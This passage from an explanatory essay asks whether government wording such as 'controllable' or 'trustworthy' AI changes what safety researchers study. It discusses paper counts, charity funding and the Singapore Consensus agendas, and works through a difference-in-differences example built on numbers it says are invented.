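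The method has some of the problems that keywords cause elsewhere. The first filter kept only papers that contained at least one word from a list that included "control", "alignment" and "trust", so papers with none of the listed words never reached the model that made the final selection. The alignment category also includes making models functional and helpful, which covers a lot of ordinary product development. Because all the institutions are American or American-owned, the results can't show whether companies have the same influence in China or Europe.

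Companies may have less influence on safety research in China. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that leading Chinese AI companies generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of its own. A difference between American and Chinese research could then reflect the two countries' companies more than their policy words. Several people Asia Society spoke to also argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese companies with less of it for safety testing. That would be another cause unrelated to vocabulary, though Chinese companies have an obvious interest in making the argument.

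### Charities

The 2026 count of safety papers at three machine-learning conferences also covered their links to safety organisations and funders. Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, about 5%. They credited the next two charities, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, in only 10 and 8 papers.

Charities may have mattered more when the field was small. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the organisations or funders on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did (16%), so most of the growth came from papers with no visible link to them.

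These figures are minimums, because the search covered a fixed list of names and only part of each paper's acknowledgements. Charitable money can also reach researchers through another funder. Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the budget for NSF's 2023 safety programme, and a scientist with one of those grants might thank only NSF. The published results compare Open Philanthropy with other charities but not with government agencies, so they don't show whether it or the agencies had more influence.

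Charities give very little to safety researchers in China, so their money could widen a gap between American and Chinese research that looks like an effect of policy. One simple check is to remove every paper that credits a charity and see whether the gap shrinks.

### Shared agendas

Researchers from different countries may also choose the same problems because they have agreed on what matters. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed in April 2025. According to Euronews (2025), the participants included people from the United States, China and the European Union, and from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Max Tegmark, one of the contributors, told Euronews that the Paris summit two months earlier had left a false impression of disagreement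 about AI safety.

The agenda was not independent of governments or companies, because Song and colleagues drew on earlier lists from the British institute, NIST, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others. They tried to include everyone's terminology, and they defined the main terms in a glossary without claiming their definitions were better than others.

In the glossary, control means monitoring a system after it is built and intervening where necessary. Alignment means creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. These definitions correspond closely to two of the eight problem codes, "monitoring, oversight and correction" for control and "specifying goals and values" for alignment. Scientists in Beijing and Brussels can use such a glossary to agree on a problem even if their governments use different words for it.

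*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps both definitions but changes the priorities. It adds societal resilience (preparing society for AI failures and misuse) as a fourth main area and gives more attention to agents, misuse and models that anyone can download. It attributes these changes to new technology and a growing number of incidents. This shows that research priorities can change without a change in vocabulary.

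Contributors to the 2026 agenda include staff of the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, who chairs a Chinese standards group, sat on the steering committee. If the agenda's terms later appear in Chinese or European policy, researchers may have supplied them.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on a broader group of more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominators includes China and the European Union but not the United States. The report now covers only risks from the most advanced AI, so unlike the 2025 edition it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The American government was therefore not alone in giving fairness less space, although Bengio and colleagues say they want the report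 to complement other assessments that cover such concerns.

Neither the *International AI Safety Report* nor the Singapore meetings can explain the jump in safety papers in 2024, because the first report came out in January 2025 and the first meeting took place that April. Both probably recorded an agreement that already existed. They could still affect funding from now on, and the 2026 Singapore agenda was written partly to inform funding decisions.

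The agreement also covers only part of the field, because both series are about general-purpose AI. The 2026 Singapore agenda explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Most of NSF's 2023 safety projects, which involved robots, vehicles and power grids, would have fallen outside this scope.

### A comparison that could isolate the word

To separate the effect of a policy word from these other causes, an analyst needs to estimate what would have happened without it. Extending the earlier trend is unlikely to work. Khanbayov and Kurban used data from 2017 to 2021 to develop warning signs for topics about to surge, then tested them on the surges of 2023 to 2025. Only 27% of the topics they flagged went on to surge, which is twice the rate for topics in general but far too low for a reliable forecast.

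A better estimate comes from a country where the word didn't change. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

*Effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)*

A₀ and A₁ are the amounts of research on the problem before and after the change of word, in the country that made the change. B₀ and B₁ are the amounts in the comparison country over the same periods. If new chatbots increased research on the problem by the same amount in both countries, subtracting B₁ − B₀ from A₁ − A₀ removes their effect.

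It doesn't remove causes that affected only the first country, such as a larger budget for all safety research. For that, the analyst repeats the calculation with a control problem, meaning one that the word should not affect, and subtracts the result:

*Adjusted effect = [(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)] − [(C₁ − C₀) − (D₁ − D₀)]*

Here C is the control problem in the country that changed its word, and D is the control problem in the comparison country.

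Suppose a country starts calling for controllable AI. The problem of interest is monitoring, oversight and correction, and the comparison problem is interpretability, which the word "control" doesn't normally cover. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Papers per 1,000 AI papers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight, country that changed its word (A) | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Oversight, comparison country (B) | 5 | 8 | +3 |
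| Interpretability, country that changed its word (C) | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| Interpretability, comparison country (D) | 6 | 8 | +2 |

Oversight research grew by 3 more papers per 1,000 in the first country than in the second (6 − 3). Interpretability research grew by 1 more (3 − 2), which the word can't explain. Subtracting that 1 from the 3 leaves an adjusted effect of 2 papers per 1,000. If the first country publishes 20,000 AI papers a year, that is 40 extra oversight papers a year.

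The table uses papers per 1,000 AI papers rather than shares of safety research because shares have to add up to 100%. If oversight's share grew, interpretability's would probably shrink, even if nobody stopped working on it. Subtracting that artificial decline from oversight's increase would exaggerate the effect of the word.

The estimate also depends on whether the analyst assumes that growth adds or multiplies. Oversight research became 1.6 times as common in the comparison country (8 ÷ 5). Interpretability became 1.5 times as common in the first country and 1.33 times as common in the second, so its growth factor was 1.125 times as large in the first. If growth multiplies, the first country should have reached 4 × 1.6 × 1.125 = 7.2 oversight papers per 1,000 without the word. It reached 10, so the estimated effect is 2.8 papers per 1,000 instead of 2. Either method is acceptable, but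 the analyst should choose one before seeing the results.

Papers usually follow a grant by one to three years, and the grant may follow the policy by a year or more. DARPA apparently hasn't announced any AI Forge awards yet, more than a year after the White House asked for the research, so most of the resulting papers will probably date from 2028 to 2030. An analyst who used 2026 as the "after" year would mainly be counting work that began under the old vocabulary.

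In Europe, the delay between a funding call and its results makes it hard to separate the effect of the call's wording from the effect of chatbots. AutoFair, a project from the 2021 call on trustworthy AI, began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The call's projects published their results while chatbots were changing what researchers studied.

Two checks would make the result more credible. The first is to plot the numbers for each year, which should show the two countries moving in parallel before the word changed. The second is to repeat the calculation with a false date, such as two years before the real announcement. An apparent effect at that date would mean that something other than the policy was causing the countries to diverge.

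A country's choice of research topics may reflect its existing strengths, since countries tend to take up topics close to their specialities. Zhou and colleagues also found that papers in a country's established areas are more likely to be highly cited, which gives scientists a reason to stay near those areas whatever the ministry says. The comparison country should therefore have had a similar mix of AI research before the policy.

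### Why existing data fall short

The first difficulty is that there are few countries to compare. Suppose one country changes the word it uses and nine similar countries don't. Even if the word had no effect, that country would have a one in ten chance of showing the largest change in research. Reading more papers would make the measurements for each country more precise, but it wouldn't add countries to the comparison.

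Suitable comparison countries also tend to publish little safety research. Japan and South Korea still had AI Safety Institutes in July 2026, judging by the contributors to the 2026 Singapore agenda. If such a country publishes 200 safety papers a year and 5% of them concern oversight, that is 10 papers, and chance alone could easily move the number between 4 and 17. Places that publish more, such as Britain and the European Union, have usually changed their own vocabulary too.

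Words and budgets often change together. The annual budget of Britain's institute was about a third larger after its name changed, while American science faced deep cuts in the year its institute dropped "safety" from its name. Comparing research on the problem the new word names with research on another problem removes the effect of a general increase or cut in funding, but not the effect of money the government reserves for the named problem. When money is reserved in this way, an analyst can estimate the effect of the whole policy but not of the word alone.

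In the United States, it is hard to find a problem to use as a comparison, because policy affected all eight problem codes at once, through AI Forge, CAISI's tasks or the loss of official support for fairness.

Cases where officials copy researchers are even harder to deal with. If officials adopt a word because work on the problem is already growing quickly, the formula will count growth that would have continued anyway as an effect of the word. A yearly plot may reveal this, since the country's research would have been growing faster than other countries' before officials adopted the word. But the plot would only show that the comparison had failed, and wouldn't provide a better estimate.

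Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. An analyst could compare university teams that depend on the funder with company laboratories that don't. This gives dozens or hundreds of groups instead of a few countries, and all of them face the same news and models. However, companies have commercial reasons to change topics, and researchers without government grants may also adopt the official vocabulary, as American economists seem to have done in 2025.

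A funder could run a cleaner test by writing two versions of a call for proposals, one asking for controllable AI and the other for trustworthy AI, with the same budget, tasks and rules. It would send each version to a random half of the eligible universities. Analysts would then remove both words from the applications and classify the research problems in them. Comparing the two halves would show within months whether the word affects what scientists propose, but it would take longer to learn whether it changes the research they do.
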